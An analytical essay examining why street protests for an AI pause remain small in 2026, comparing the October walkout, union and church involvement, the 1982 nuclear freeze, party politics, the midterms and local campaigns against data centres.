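An American coalition held a national walkout to freeze AI on 20 October 2026, with the backing of 22 organisations. One of them was a nurses' union with about 225,000 members, but only about two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco. The walkout was a rough test of a theory from the 1970s that explains why stronger movements might see bigger surges of protest. West Germany, for example, had the strongest anti-nuclear movement before Chernobyl and the biggest surge of protest after it.

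### What a union or church supplies

John McCarthy and Mayer Zald set out resource mobilisation theory in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (1977). They were among the 1970s sociologists who thought grievances were too common to explain protest, so they looked instead at money, labour and the organisations that collect them. They also acknowledged that campaigners sometimes create grievances themselves.

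McCarthy and Zald separated a movement's adherents, who share its goals, from its constituents, who give it time or money. Most people who tell pollsters that AI should slow down are adherents who have never given a campaign anything. McCarthy and Zald also expected organisations that rely on isolated supporters to get less steady help than those whose supporters know each other. PauseAI UK gained tens of thousands of sign-ups in September 2026, and most of those people probably joined alone.

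Campaigners can find supporters who know each other most quickly through mobilising structures, the existing organisations and networks they use to recruit people to act together. During the bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama, in 1955 and 1956, Black churches hosted mass meetings, collected money and ran cars to take people to work. Their ministers already spoke every Sunday to congregations that trusted them.

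Much of what a union supplies to a protest is basic organisation. In *NYC Stands with Minneapolis Rally Fri 1/23 Union Square at 4 pm*, PSC, the union for staff at the City University of New York, asked members to register on a web form for a march against the federal immigration agency. It told them to meet at 3.45 p.m. beside a subway entrance and look for union staff in orange vests carrying red and white signs. Members who came alone would know where to go and whom to join, which removes some of the embarrassment of protesting. The form also gave the union a list of people to remind.

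Unions can bring a lot of people this way. More than 100,000 people joined the No Kings march in New York on 18 October 2025, according to *Union Members Join Tens of Thousands at No Kings NYC Mobilization* by NYC CLC, the city's federation of unions. Thousands of union members set off from their own starting point, and thousands more walked in the main march. Banners from the Communications Workers led the union marchers, who included teachers, transit workers and nurses, according to CWA District 1's *Thousands of Union Members Turn Out to Say*. The country's two big teachers' unions also belonged to the national coalition, according to Education International's *No Kings* (2025), which puts national turnout at over 7 million.

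If each mention of "thousands" of union members in New York means 3,000 to 9,000 people, union members made up between 6 and 18 per cent of the crowd. Most marchers came some other way, as did half of those at the 2003 Iraq marches. So unions are not essential to a large protest once the whole country is talking about the issue. But even 6,000 union members would be six times the highest count for any march for an AI pause, and a group that size could draw in people who won't join a small crowd.

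### The walkout of 20 October

Irreplaceable held 50 rallies, including some in Los Angeles, New York and Florida and some on college campuses, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). Signs outside OpenAI read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

Dozens of students joined the walkout at SUNY Purchase, a state college north of New York City, according to News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026). Students at Fordham University also walked out, but the station gave no number. Two days before the Boston walkout, Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) reported that organisers expected students from seven universities, along with professors and workers, outside the Massachusetts State House.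 No one seems to have published a count of the crowd afterwards.

Neither Irreplaceable nor the press seems to have published a national total. If all 50 rallies drew 24 to 60 people, like the two with reported sizes, between 1,200 and 3,000 people took part. A few larger rallies, possibly including Boston's, could have raised the total a good deal. Even an average of 200 people per rally would give only 10,000, or one for every 700 people at No Kings the year before.

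SUNY Purchase had a far higher turnout for its size than San Francisco. The college has roughly 3,000 students, so "dozens" means about 1 to 3 per cent of them, while two dozen people out of six million Bay Area adults is one in 250,000. The comparison is uneven because a student could join between classes, whereas someone in Oakland had to cross the bay on a working day. But being easy to join is an advantage of holding a protest on a campus, where students could also see their friends going.

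Ryan Dolinsky, a senior studying mathematics and computer science, feared that AI would take the entry-level coding jobs that graduates rely on. Zoe Marks, another senior, complained that people could no longer write a basic essay without it. Neither worry is about extinction, so the turnout at Purchase is weak evidence of how many students would protest for a pause on safety grounds.

### What the partners contributed

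On 16 October, four days before the walkout, Irreplaceable listed 22 partners. They included Women's March, the youth climate group Sunrise Movement and the consumer group Public Citizen. National Nurses United was the only union, and there were no churches. PauseAI and PauseAI US were not on the list.

Only one partner's role in the day seems to be on record. KQED reported that Max Blair of Stop the AI Race spoke outside OpenAI's office. His group had held a rally outside the Dreamforce conference a month earlier, and Torrez put that crowd at about two dozen too. On those counts, the other 21 partners did not increase San Francisco's usual turnout. They may well have emailed their members or shared posts, which a local reporter would not see.

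An organisation can endorse a protest in a few minutes, but turning out members takes staff time and uses up goodwill, because people who get an appeal every week stop answering. One percent of National Nurses United's members would have been 2,250 nurses, probably about as many people as took part nationwide. If the union had tried hard to bring its members, reporters would probably have noticed nurses in the crowds.

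The partners also had very little time. On 13 October, a week before the walkout, a workshop at MIT was still inviting people to help organise it, according to its sign-up form, *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026). The next day Irreplaceable had 18 partners and was still confirming sites. By 16 October it listed 22 sites, 19 of them campuses, each with the note "Details coming soon". None was in California, New York or Florida, so either the list was incomplete or local organisers arranged the rallies in those states in the last few days. A union branch that meets once a month could not have discussed the walkout, voted on it and booked a coach in that time.

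Some partners had few members to offer. Vael Gates founded one of them, Humans in Control, in January 2026, and the group was still advertising for volunteers after a new director took over in August. Others, such as the women's rights group UltraViolet, work mainly online. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, a November round-up of such groups, Gates (2026) stressed that grassroots work takes time and that money takes time to have an effect.

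Calling the protest a walkout made it harder for the one union on the list to help. Most American union contracts forbid strikes during their term, and a nurse who left a ward mid-shift could endanger patients. The Boston rally ran from 1 p.m. to 3 p.m. on a Tuesday, which suits students much better than people with day jobs. The City University union's march was also on a weekday, but it started at 4 p.m.

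The congressional elections two weeks later probably kept some partners' staff busy, especially at groups such as Voters of Tomorrow, which encourages young people to vote. The elections didn't stop people from joining the No Kings gatherings three days before the walkout, but those gatherings were about voting.

According to its own timetable, Irreplaceable held the walkout before it had built its coalition. The timetable sets aside 2026 to "build the base" and 2027 to bring nurses, teachers and faith leaders together with labour and consumer organisations. The walkout is therefore good evidence that endorsements alone don't bring many people out to protest. It is weak evidence for or against the explanation that protests stay small because allies have stayed away, since most of the allies had not yet done anything that would bring people out.

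The 50 rallies could provide a better test of that explanation if Irreplaceable published the sign-ups and host for each one, which it presumably has. If rallies backed by a union branch or an established campus group drew several times as many people as the others, that would suggest allies matter. The comparison would be imperfect, because established groups tend to exist where people already care about politics.

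### What unions want from AI

Unions have spoken often about AI, mostly about who controls it at work. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the leaders of many of the biggest American unions appeared with Bernie Sanders to attack "AI oligarchs". The leaders called for an equitable rollout with workers in charge, not for an end to the rollout.

When unions do protest about AI, they are often bargaining with an employer. The American Federation of Musicians rallied in Times Square for fair wages and a stop to AI's use of their work as its negotiators resumed talks with Sony, Universal and other record labels, according to NYC CLC's *Fair Contract for Musicians And Stop A.I. Theft!*. Fox News' *New York Times Guild rallies for AI protections and fair contract terms* describes a rally by *New York Times* staff outside the newspaper's headquarters over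 AI protections, pay and hybrid working. These protesters had an employer who could grant their demands in a contract, whereas a union leader who urges members to march for a treaty with China can't promise anything so definite.

National Nurses United takes a similarly practical view. Its president, Cathy Kennedy, endorsed a "People's AI Action Plan" in a statement published by the research group AI Now Institute. She said that nurses supported AI that improved care and opposed AI that was untested or that hospitals used to cut labour costs. A pause on training more powerful models would not remove software that hospitals have already bought, and it might delay tools that nurses would like.

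A pause could still serve unions. More capable systems can do more of union members' work, and a halt would give negotiators time to catch up with the systems already on sale. Kennedy's objection to untested AI is close to PauseAI's demand that developers prove safety first. But some construction workers earn their living building data centres, so a federation of unions may find it harder to agree on a freeze than on a rule about layoffs.

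Unions have also put effort into elections. In June 2026 tech workers and unions launched the Guardrails Alliance, a $5 million super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns), according to *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026). It set out to counter more than $100 million from Silicon Valley supporting AI-friendly candidates. A union that wants new laws may sensibly choose to help a candidate rather than organise a march, even if it agrees with the marchers.

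In Britain, people who signed up with Pull the Plug for its London march on 5 December could choose to walk in a trade union bloc, alongside blocs for climate campaigners, students and others. The whole march drew only hundreds of people, so no union can have brought many members.

### Churches and broad coalitions

Churches have fewer reasons to hesitate over a pause, because they don't negotiate with AI companies and their members are used to hearing them speak about life and death. Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals in May 2025 that he had chosen his name partly because AI posed new challenges to human dignity and labour, as industry had in the time of Leo XIII. Two religious bodies, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association, signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in March 2026. So did the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the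 technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation.

The declaration has 34 principles under five themes, one of which is keeping humans in charge, according to AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). Its backers ranged from progressives to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. That breadth should impress members of Congress, but it is harder to turn into street protests. Bannon's followers and the teachers who marched against Trump can sign the same text without wanting to march together. A list of 34 principles also gives a minister little to ask a congregation to do in the coming days.

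Distrust of AI companies can divide groups that agree about the danger. After the labs' chief executives endorsed a slowdown in September, the digital rights group Fight for the Future published a statement titled *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). The statement wrongly described the executives as calling for a "pause". Campaigners who think a pause is the industry's idea may hesitate to march for one. Irreplaceable avoids some of this problem by naming the technology chiefs as its opponents.

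### The nuclear freeze campaign

Irreplaceable cites the nuclear freeze campaign as its model and tells supporters, "They walked out in 1982." But the Central Park rally of 12 June 1982 was on a Saturday, so few people had to leave work for it. It also followed two years of organising.

*Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) traces the nuclear freeze campaign to Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student at MIT, who published a four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in 1980. She proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She thought most people avoided campaigns against single weapons because these involved technical arguments and asked one side to give something up alone. A freeze on both sides was simple enough to explain on a doorstep. PauseAI's demand for a global halt has the same structure, though the public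 has to take more on trust about what the halt would prevent.

In 1980 Randy Kehler, a Vietnam draft resister, and other peace activists put a nuclear freeze question on the ballot in three state Senate districts in western Massachusetts. It won 59 per cent of the vote in districts that Ronald Reagan carried. In March 1982 more than 150 Vermont town meetings endorsed a freeze. These votes could not bind the federal government, but they gave volunteers a reason to knock on doors, a date to work towards and a result they could win within months. Organisers for an AI pause had no equivalent votes to campaign around in 2026.

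Later freeze votes covered about a third of the American electorate, and Lovely calls them the largest single-issue referendum in the country's history up to then. Most took place in November 1982, five months after the rally, so they can't explain its size.

The campaign's allies included labour unions, retired admirals, mainstream Democrats and people who wanted a balanced budget. Henry Maar, who wrote a history of the movement, concluded that religious groups were its most important backers and called the Catholic bishops its "moral backbone". The bishops' joint letter on nuclear war came out after the rally, in May 1983, but many individual bishops and Protestant churches had backed a freeze by the time of the rally.

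| | Nuclear freeze rally | Walkout to freeze AI |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Saturday 12 June 1982 | Tuesday 20 October 2026 |
| Time since the campaign began | Just over two years | Two months |
| Unions | Several in the coalition | One among 22 partners |
| Churches | The most important backers, in Maar's view | None among the partners |
| Local votes beforehand | Massachusetts districts and Vermont towns | None |
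| Turnout | About 1 million, in one place (Lovely) | Perhaps 1,200 to 3,000, in 50 places (estimate) |

The freeze campaign had other advantages in 1982 besides its allies. Reagan's administration frightened people by talking as if the country could survive a nuclear war, and one defence official said that everybody would make it "if there are enough shovels to go around". The United Nations was holding a special session on disarmament in New York that June, which gave marchers a reason to be there on that day. The campaign could also draw on older peace and anti-nuclear groups. One rally can't show how much of the crowd came because of the churches and how much because of the administration's talk about nuclear war.

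Time alone doesn't explain the difference, either. PauseAI was three and a half years old when it marched in London in November 2026, older than the freeze campaign was when it reached Central Park, yet at most about 1,000 people came. PauseAI has mostly recruited one person at a time, while freeze campaigners could speak to whole congregations and union branches. That fits McCarthy and Zald's theory better than the view that people only need longer to get used to the idea.

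If Irreplaceable built its coalition at the freeze campaign's pace, it would hold its mass rally in the autumn of 2028, just before a presidential election. Gates thinks there is little time to slow AI and that too few people are acting on it. If so, two years of visiting parishes and union branches may be too slow, though nobody has shown a quicker way to draw a crowd that large.

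## Parties, elections and the lack of a political home

In March 1982, three months before the nuclear freeze rally in Central Park, Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a resolution calling for a freeze. The campaign for an AI pause has no such bipartisan sponsors. Its best-known supporter in Congress, Bernie Sanders, is an independent, and neither major American party has adopted its demand. Some people who want a pause may therefore see no sign that a march would achieve anything.

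### Opportunity and threat

Political opportunity means features of the political system that make protest look worthwhile. Sidney Tarrow's *Power in Movement* (1994) lists several, including influential allies, shifting party loyalties and splits among the powerful. Doug McAdam had earlier used the idea to explain the civil rights movement in *Political Process and the Development of Black Insurgency* (1982). Millions of Black Americans had moved from the rural South, where few could vote, to northern cities in states that decided presidential elections, so presidents had more reason to seek their votes. McAdam thought people also needed organisations, such as churches and colleges, and had to believe that protest could now succeed.

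A political opening changes the calculation in Olson's argument by raising p, the chance that one person's presence makes a difference. For an AI march, p is close to zero.

Other sociologists found that people also protest when politics turns against them. Jack Goldstone and Charles Tilly argued in 2001 that threat, the harm a group expects if it does nothing, can lead people to protest even when they have little hope of success. The nuclear freeze movement may be an example. David Meyer argued in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990) that it grew because Ronald Reagan's administration shut out of decisions the supporters of arms control, who then took their case to the public.

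Together the two findings can explain almost any turnout after the fact, because a friendly government gives people hope and a hostile one gives them a reason to march. Gamson and Meyer warned in 1996 that the concept of political opportunity risked becoming a "sponge" that soaked up everything around a movement.

September 2026 offered both a political opening and a threat. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, pointed out that President Trump's resistance to more oversight put him at odds with Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. This clear split among the powerful came with a frightening warning that the president would not act on. Tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI UK, but the American protests that month were tiny. The opening and the threat were not enough by themselves, which fits McAdam's view that people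 also need organisations.

### Concern in both parties, trust in neither

The AP-NORC poll of late September found that majorities of both Democrats and Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, but neither party was clearly more trusted to handle it. Labow reports that 23 per cent of adults trusted the Democrats more and 21 per cent the Republicans, a difference well within the margin of error, while 39 per cent trusted neither. Even among people who identify with a party, only about half thought their own was better equipped, according to Ortutay and Sanders. Stephanie Stewart, the Utah science teacher who blamed Trump and the industry, did not expect Democrats to do better, and said of politicians in Washington, "You're all just sitting there."

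Only 31 per cent approved of Trump's handling of AI, but the 67 per cent who disapproved do not all want a slowdown. Some presumably dislike everything he does, and others may want him to help the industry more.

Trump opposes slowing AI because he thinks China would gain an advantage. His vice president, JD Vance, worries that heavy regulation would let the biggest companies shut out smaller competitors. When the chief executives asked for government oversight in September, Vance said it felt like a "Trojan horse" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Where the candidates stand on AI*). Republicans who distrust technology companies might otherwise support a pause, but Vance's argument gives them a reason to distrust it too.

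### Which politicians back a pause

In August 2026 Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates whether they supported Sanders's call for AI companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". None embraced it, and about half, including Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg, did not reply (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026, *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development*). Almost nobody criticised Sanders either. Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, came closest, saying, "A pause is fine — but then what?"

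The September warnings made Democrats bolder about AI safety, but not about a pause. California Governor Newsom issued an executive order on AI that month, and *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (Curi, 2026) described Democratic contenders as seizing on the alarm.

The bill that Sanders and Casar announced on 23 September goes much further. It would pause advanced AI until federal rules exist, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress that had failed to agree on much milder rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described it as a project of leading progressives. The Democrats' new majorities improve its chances, but most of the party's best-known figures had avoided the question a month earlier.

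Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, supports a narrower power to pause. In the summer of 2026, she and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on safety and transparency. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) says she is revising it so that the government could pause a company's models if the company failed to control catastrophic risks. The government could impose this pause on one company while the others carried on. Independent evaluators would work inside the largest labs, and developers would have to report near misses.

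| Politicians | Position in 2026 | Pause on frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | Against slowing AI, because of China | No |
| Vance | Suspects the big companies' motives for wanting regulation | No |
| Sanders and Casar | Ban superintelligence; stop advanced AI until federal rules exist | Yes, until the rules exist |
| Trahan | Independent checks and a power to pause unsafe models | Only for companies that fail to control the risk |
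| Nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates | Asked about a halt in August | None embraced it |
| British government | Heed the warnings and work with other countries | No promise |

### Whether a party would help

Some Democrats think their party should make AI its own issue. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, told Axios that failing to do so was "a big strategic error". The climate campaigner Bill McKibben saw a chance for some politician to take a career-defining stand in *It's Time for the Democrats to Run Against the AI Apocalypse* (2026). GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* quotes the analyst Daponte-Smith, who wondered whether someone would come to dominate either party by campaigning on AI, as Trump did with trade.

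A party can supply much of what pause campaigners lack, including lists of volunteers, local offices, donors, politicians whose speeches reporters attend, and supporters who already know one another. When both parties are worried about AI but neither leads on it, their members don't get party emails about a march. Supporters also learn from party leaders which issues matter, so silence from both parties probably helps to keep AI low among voters' priorities.

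A pause campaign that lost every Republican sympathiser would still have a large pool of potential marchers. If about 80 million American adults think of themselves as Democrats, which is a round guess, some 61 million of them think AI is developing too quickly. If one in a thousand of those marched, the crowd would be 61,000, about 60 times the highest count for any pause march.

If the pause movement allied itself with the Democrats, it would struggle to get the treaty it marches for. The United States can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present vote for it, which means 67 votes when all attend. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing for companies by the law firm WilmerHale, counts 55 Democratic seats after the midterms. Even if every Democrat voted for PauseAI's treaty, it would need 12 Republicans. The lack of a party home may therefore keep marches small but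 help a treaty pass, because Republicans can support it without seeming to side with their opponents.

A party can also end a protest movement by adopting its demand. The House passed a nuclear freeze resolution in 1983, and the Democrats put a freeze in their 1984 platform. The movement faded as politicians took over the issue. Reagan won 49 states in the 1984 election, and the freeze never became policy, although he later signed a treaty with Moscow that removed a whole class of nuclear missiles.

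By the end of October 2026, AI was becoming a partisan issue. Democrats spent $4 million on advertisements to test whether anxiety about AI would hurt Republicans in four competitive House races (Curi 2026, *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races*). If this continues, pause campaigners may end up with a party home even if they don't want one.

### AI in the November midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on 3 November. WilmerHale called AI a newly prominent issue because candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Addressing these concerns doesn't require a halt to frontier AI, so the campaign brought pause advocates attention but little support for a pause.

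AI probably did not decide the result. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis for Transformer, Hashim (2026) judged that AI had decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures, most of them about data centres. Trahan cites exit polls in which voters called AI and data centres a major factor. Both could be right, because a voter with several major factors might have voted the same way without one of them. Trahan is also promoting a bill, and the exit polls combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose for local reasons.

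The AI industry's election spending achieved little. Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, wants light national regulation that overrides state laws. Its donors include investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. The network's groups spent $4.8 million on the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counted a combined $250 million in spending by cryptocurrency and AI groups, and found that most of what they spent on competitive races went to losing candidates.

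Hashim's claim that the pro-safety groups "won big" is too generous. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million in June supporting Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and he came second in the Democratic primary. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was a smaller setback for AI safety than for Bores. In November, most of the Republicans supported by either network lost.

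Republicans lose in a Democratic landslide for many reasons, so the results can't show that voters punished the industry's candidates for taking its money. The primary is slightly better evidence because both candidates were Democrats, and the industry's opponent lost it to someone with similar views on safety. Even so, Hashim expects the results to make members of Congress fear the industry's money less and pass a bill stronger than the original FRONTIER Act early in 2027, though the bill would still need Trump's signature.

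### Voting and lobbying instead of marching

If Congress is about to write strong rules, a worried person might reasonably think a vote or a letter will do more than a march. Peter Eisinger's 1973 study of protest in 43 American cities supports a version of this idea. He found the most protest under city governments that were partly open to outsiders. People could get what they wanted from very open governments by asking, while protest under closed governments looked useless or dangerous.

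Voting is unlikely to have kept many people from protesting. It takes little time, and surveys have long found that people who protest are more likely than others to vote and to contact politicians. An American election also can't explain why the London marches were small.

Donors who pay for an advertisement can't spend the same dollars on a march. Public First spent about 25 times as much on the Bores campaign as PauseAI says it has operated on in total since 2023. The donors would not necessarily have paid for protests, and Anthropic would be unlikely to fund one outside its own office. Still, the comparison shows where the money for AI safety campaigning went in 2026, and the largest known donor wants safeguards on frontier development, not a halt.

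Some insiders have taken a public stand in other ways. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill under their own names. Scholz, speaking for himself, said the industry's current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. Signing such a statement probably carries more professional risk than standing in a crowd, so fear of being seen can't be the only reason people like them don't march. They may expect a bill to achieve more.

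Activists in Washington will have plenty to do in 2027 besides organising protests. Democrats can issue subpoenas from 3 January, and *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the inquiries they have promised, including one into the chip maker Nvidia. A Democratic group has also begun looking for ways to answer voters' worries about AI before the 2028 presidential election (ABC News, *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda*, 2026). These efforts could draw activists away from organising marches, or give them something to march for.

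### Britain

In Britain the government was friendlier, but no large party seems to have adopted a pause as policy. In her September speech on heeding the warnings, the deputy prime minister, Louise Haigh, also spoke of "clearly huge risks to our national security and society" without the right guard-rails, Foot reported. Neither she nor the parliamentarians who had pressed for international safeguards went as far as PauseAI UK, which wants the government to stop companies developing the next generation of AI.

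The London and San Francisco crowds were similar in size before September, but in November London's was probably several times larger. Political opportunity theory would predict this if British ministers' words had given people hope. But the London march was on a Saturday and the San Francisco protest on a working day, and PauseAI UK had just gained tens of thousands of contacts to invite. Comparing two cities isn't enough to separate the effect of a friendlier government from the effect of a longer mailing list.

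### Predictions for 2027

These explanations lead to different predictions about protests under the new Congress. Leicht argues in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that campaigners who want AI legislation should act between the midterms and the next primaries, before party contests make agreement harder. If political opportunity drives protest, marches in Washington should grow during those months, while hearings are under way and Democrats are competing to lead on AI. If threat matters more, the larger crowds should come after a setback, such as a presidential veto of a strong safety bill. A veto would also give protesters a specific decision to oppose, as the plan to restart two reactors did in Japan in 2012.

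If turnout instead rises and falls with the number of paid organisers, whatever Congress and the president do, the lack of a party home matters less than people who favour that explanation think. The next two years in the United States would still be only one case, so researchers would need to make the same forecasts for Britain and other countries with active PauseAI groups.

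## Local opposition to data centres and worry about jobs

Hashim thought AI had decided few votes in November 2026 except where a data centre was at issue. AI companies train and run their models in data centres, which are warehouses of computers. Merino counted measures to ban or restrict data centres in eight states in *Voters will decide on 41 data center ballot measures amid rising backlash* (2026). AFP's *'We're not for sale'* (2026) reports that voters in dozens of cities approved such limits. Many of the places were small and rural, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Data Center Ballot Measures Pass by Wide Margins in Dozens of Communities*.

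People who fight data centres and people who march for an AI pause oppose much the same industry in the same years, but a data centre is in a specific place. Comparing the two groups is therefore a way to test whether pause protests stay small because the harm is hard to tie to a location.

### How Monterey Park kept out a data centre

Monterey Park is a city of about 62,000 people east of Los Angeles. The investment firm HMC StratCap bought a vacant 16-acre office complex there in late 2024, according to Techstrong IT. *Rage against the machine* (Wang, 2026) reports that five residents decided to stop a plan for a data centre the size of four football fields when it came up at the city council in December 2025. One of the organisers, Hrag Balian, said none of them had done anything like it before. They copied what had worked in Virginia and Pennsylvania.

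The residents began by telling people they knew, then knocked on doors and handed out flyers on busy streets. The city is two-thirds Asian and a quarter Hispanic, so the group printed everything in English, Chinese and Spanish. The flyers were about the strain on the power grid, higher electricity bills and noise. The site would also have had 14 diesel generators, whose exhaust can cause breathing problems. A petition gathered nearly 5,000 signatures, or 8 per cent of the population, although some signers may have lived elsewhere. The residents and SGV Progressive Action, a local racial justice group, held a teach-in and a rally that drew hundreds.

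SGV Progressive Action, the Asian Youth Collective and the Montebello Teachers Association each brought their own members to testify at the council meeting on 21 January 2026. The city then halted data-centre construction for 45 days and promised to look into a permanent ban. The campaign had taken six weeks.

The developer withdrew its application in April, according to The Real Deal (2026). On 2 June residents voted by 10,321 to 1,362 for a permanent ban, according to the county's official count, cited in Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. Only another citywide vote can undo the ban.

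The rally was no bigger than a London march for a pause. If 300 people came, that was one for every 200 residents of Monterey Park, while the 300 who marched in London in February were one for every 30,000 Londoners. But a few hundred people can fill a city council meeting and frighten its members, whereas a march of that size in central London causes little disruption.

### How many projects, and how many opponents

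Most figures for the scale of these disputes come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs. It sells detailed reports on the political risk to data centres, so it has some reason to make the risk look large. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, from January to March. The total for all of 2025 was 48 projects worth $156 billion (Fortune, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026 the total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion, still more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking in that period, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

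A delay may last only weeks, so counting cancellations is a stricter measure than counting delays. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) cites Relae's count of 16 projects cancelled after local opposition in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Of the 16, local governments refused seven outright and blocked four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

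Fortune (2026) reported that Data Center Watch had counted 396 groups opposed to data centres at the end of 2025 and 833 three months later. By the second quarter there were 843, in every state but Hawaii. If each had 20 active members, about 17,000 people would be involved, but nobody seems to have counted the members, and some groups may be little more than a Facebook page.

News stories often mention that 72 per cent of Americans oppose an AI data centre in their community. EconoTimes attributes the figure to Quinnipiac's poll of late September 2026, in which 21 per cent supported one. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65 per cent were opposed, according to Quorum Report's *Poll finds 65 percent of Americans oppose construction of data centers* (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports 61 per cent for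 June and July. That figure is probably lower because respondents could say they neither supported nor opposed one, and a quarter did.

Those majorities are no larger than the majority for slowing AI. In the same Quinnipiac poll that found 72 per cent against a local data centre, 77 per cent wanted companies to slow down or stop AI development, so the difference in protest can't come from how many people agree. It doesn't come from one party either. Annenberg found majorities of both Democrats (69 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) against local data centres. In February, Wang described "Stop the Steal" activists and democratic socialists working together against them in Michigan.

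### Why neighbours turn up

Quinnipiac's March poll offered opponents three possible reasons. Of these opponents, 72 per cent said electricity costs were part of the reason, 64 per cent said water use and 41 per cent said noise. The list left out many other concerns. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports a poll in which many Americans cared more about how a data centre would affect life in their community than about their bills.

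The harm people fear from a data centre is usually still in the future, as it is with superintelligence. Only 8 per cent of the Americans who oppose data centres live near one, according to an advisory firm's report cited by Fortune (2026). But people can visit an existing one. In 2024, after a developer proposed a data centre in Peculiar, Missouri, local property developer Chad Buck and some neighbours drove to Nebraska to see Google's and Meta's. He told the Press Herald that they looked "more like a maximum-security prison" than the pictures in the proposal. He posted his own photographs on a Facebook page called Don't Dump Data on Peculiar and asked people who had fought data centres in other states to contribute.

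Patti DiPardo Livergood, who lived across the street from the proposed site in Peculiar, told the town's hearing that she had taken her house off the market because nobody would consider buying it while a data centre might be built nearby. Bassett, in *Peculiar unanimously kills data center*, counted 13 people who spoke against the plan that evening. The planning commission had split three to three the week before, but the elected board voted unanimously to remove data centres from the uses allowed in the town's light industrial zone. Some board members said city staff had misled them about how much power and water the site would need.

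When only 13 people speak, each one can affect the outcome. Suppose a homeowner expects to lose $50,000 if a data centre opens, and one more speaker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing the board's vote. The expected benefit of speaking, Olson's p × B, is then $50, compared with a penny for the Londoner deciding whether to march for a pause. That is a reasonable return for an evening.

Hearings on data centres also give opponents a deadline. In Archbald, Pennsylvania, the borough council had to vote by the close of business on 27 March 2026, or state law would have approved the developer's zoning application automatically. DeSmog's *Pennsylvania Town Votes Buzzer-Beater ‘No’ on Data Center Mega-Project* (2026) describes the hurried meeting. Opponents of the plan could not wait until the following year to object. Pause campaigners choose their own dates, so a sympathiser who misses one march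 can go to the next.

The local officials who decide on data centres live in the town and need its votes. Developers in Matthews, North Carolina, took their project off the agenda after the mayor told them it faced unanimous defeat, Fortune (2026) reported. In Cassville, Wisconsin, residents voted directly and passed a data centre ban by 44 votes to none, though they did not know who wanted to build the proposed one or where (Wisconsin Watch, *In rural Wisconsin, a town pushes aside a plan*, 2026).

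Neighbours can also reach each other easily. In Menomonie, Wisconsin, a town of just over 16,000, a Facebook group against a proposed data centre had more than 8,000 members, according to Data Center Frontier's *Community Watch* (2025), though some probably lived elsewhere. In Indiana, many rural residents already had campaigning experience because they had recently fought solar farms. Conservatives and environmentalists there worked together to hold town halls, train canvassers and file lawsuits.

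Local opposition doesn't always stop a data centre. Hundreds of residents opposed one at a meeting in Festus, Missouri, in March 2026, but the council approved it in return for $3 million a year, later rising to $5 million, St. Louis Public Radio (2026) reported. A week later, voters removed every council member standing for re-election, according to Gizmodo. *A Michigan farm town voted down plans* (Goldman, 2026) describes how construction of a huge data centre for OpenAI and Oracle began in Saline Township, Michigan, weeks after the township had voted it down.

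| Place | Who turned out | Decision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peculiar, Missouri, 2024 | 13 speakers against | Board removed data centres from the zone | Bassett |
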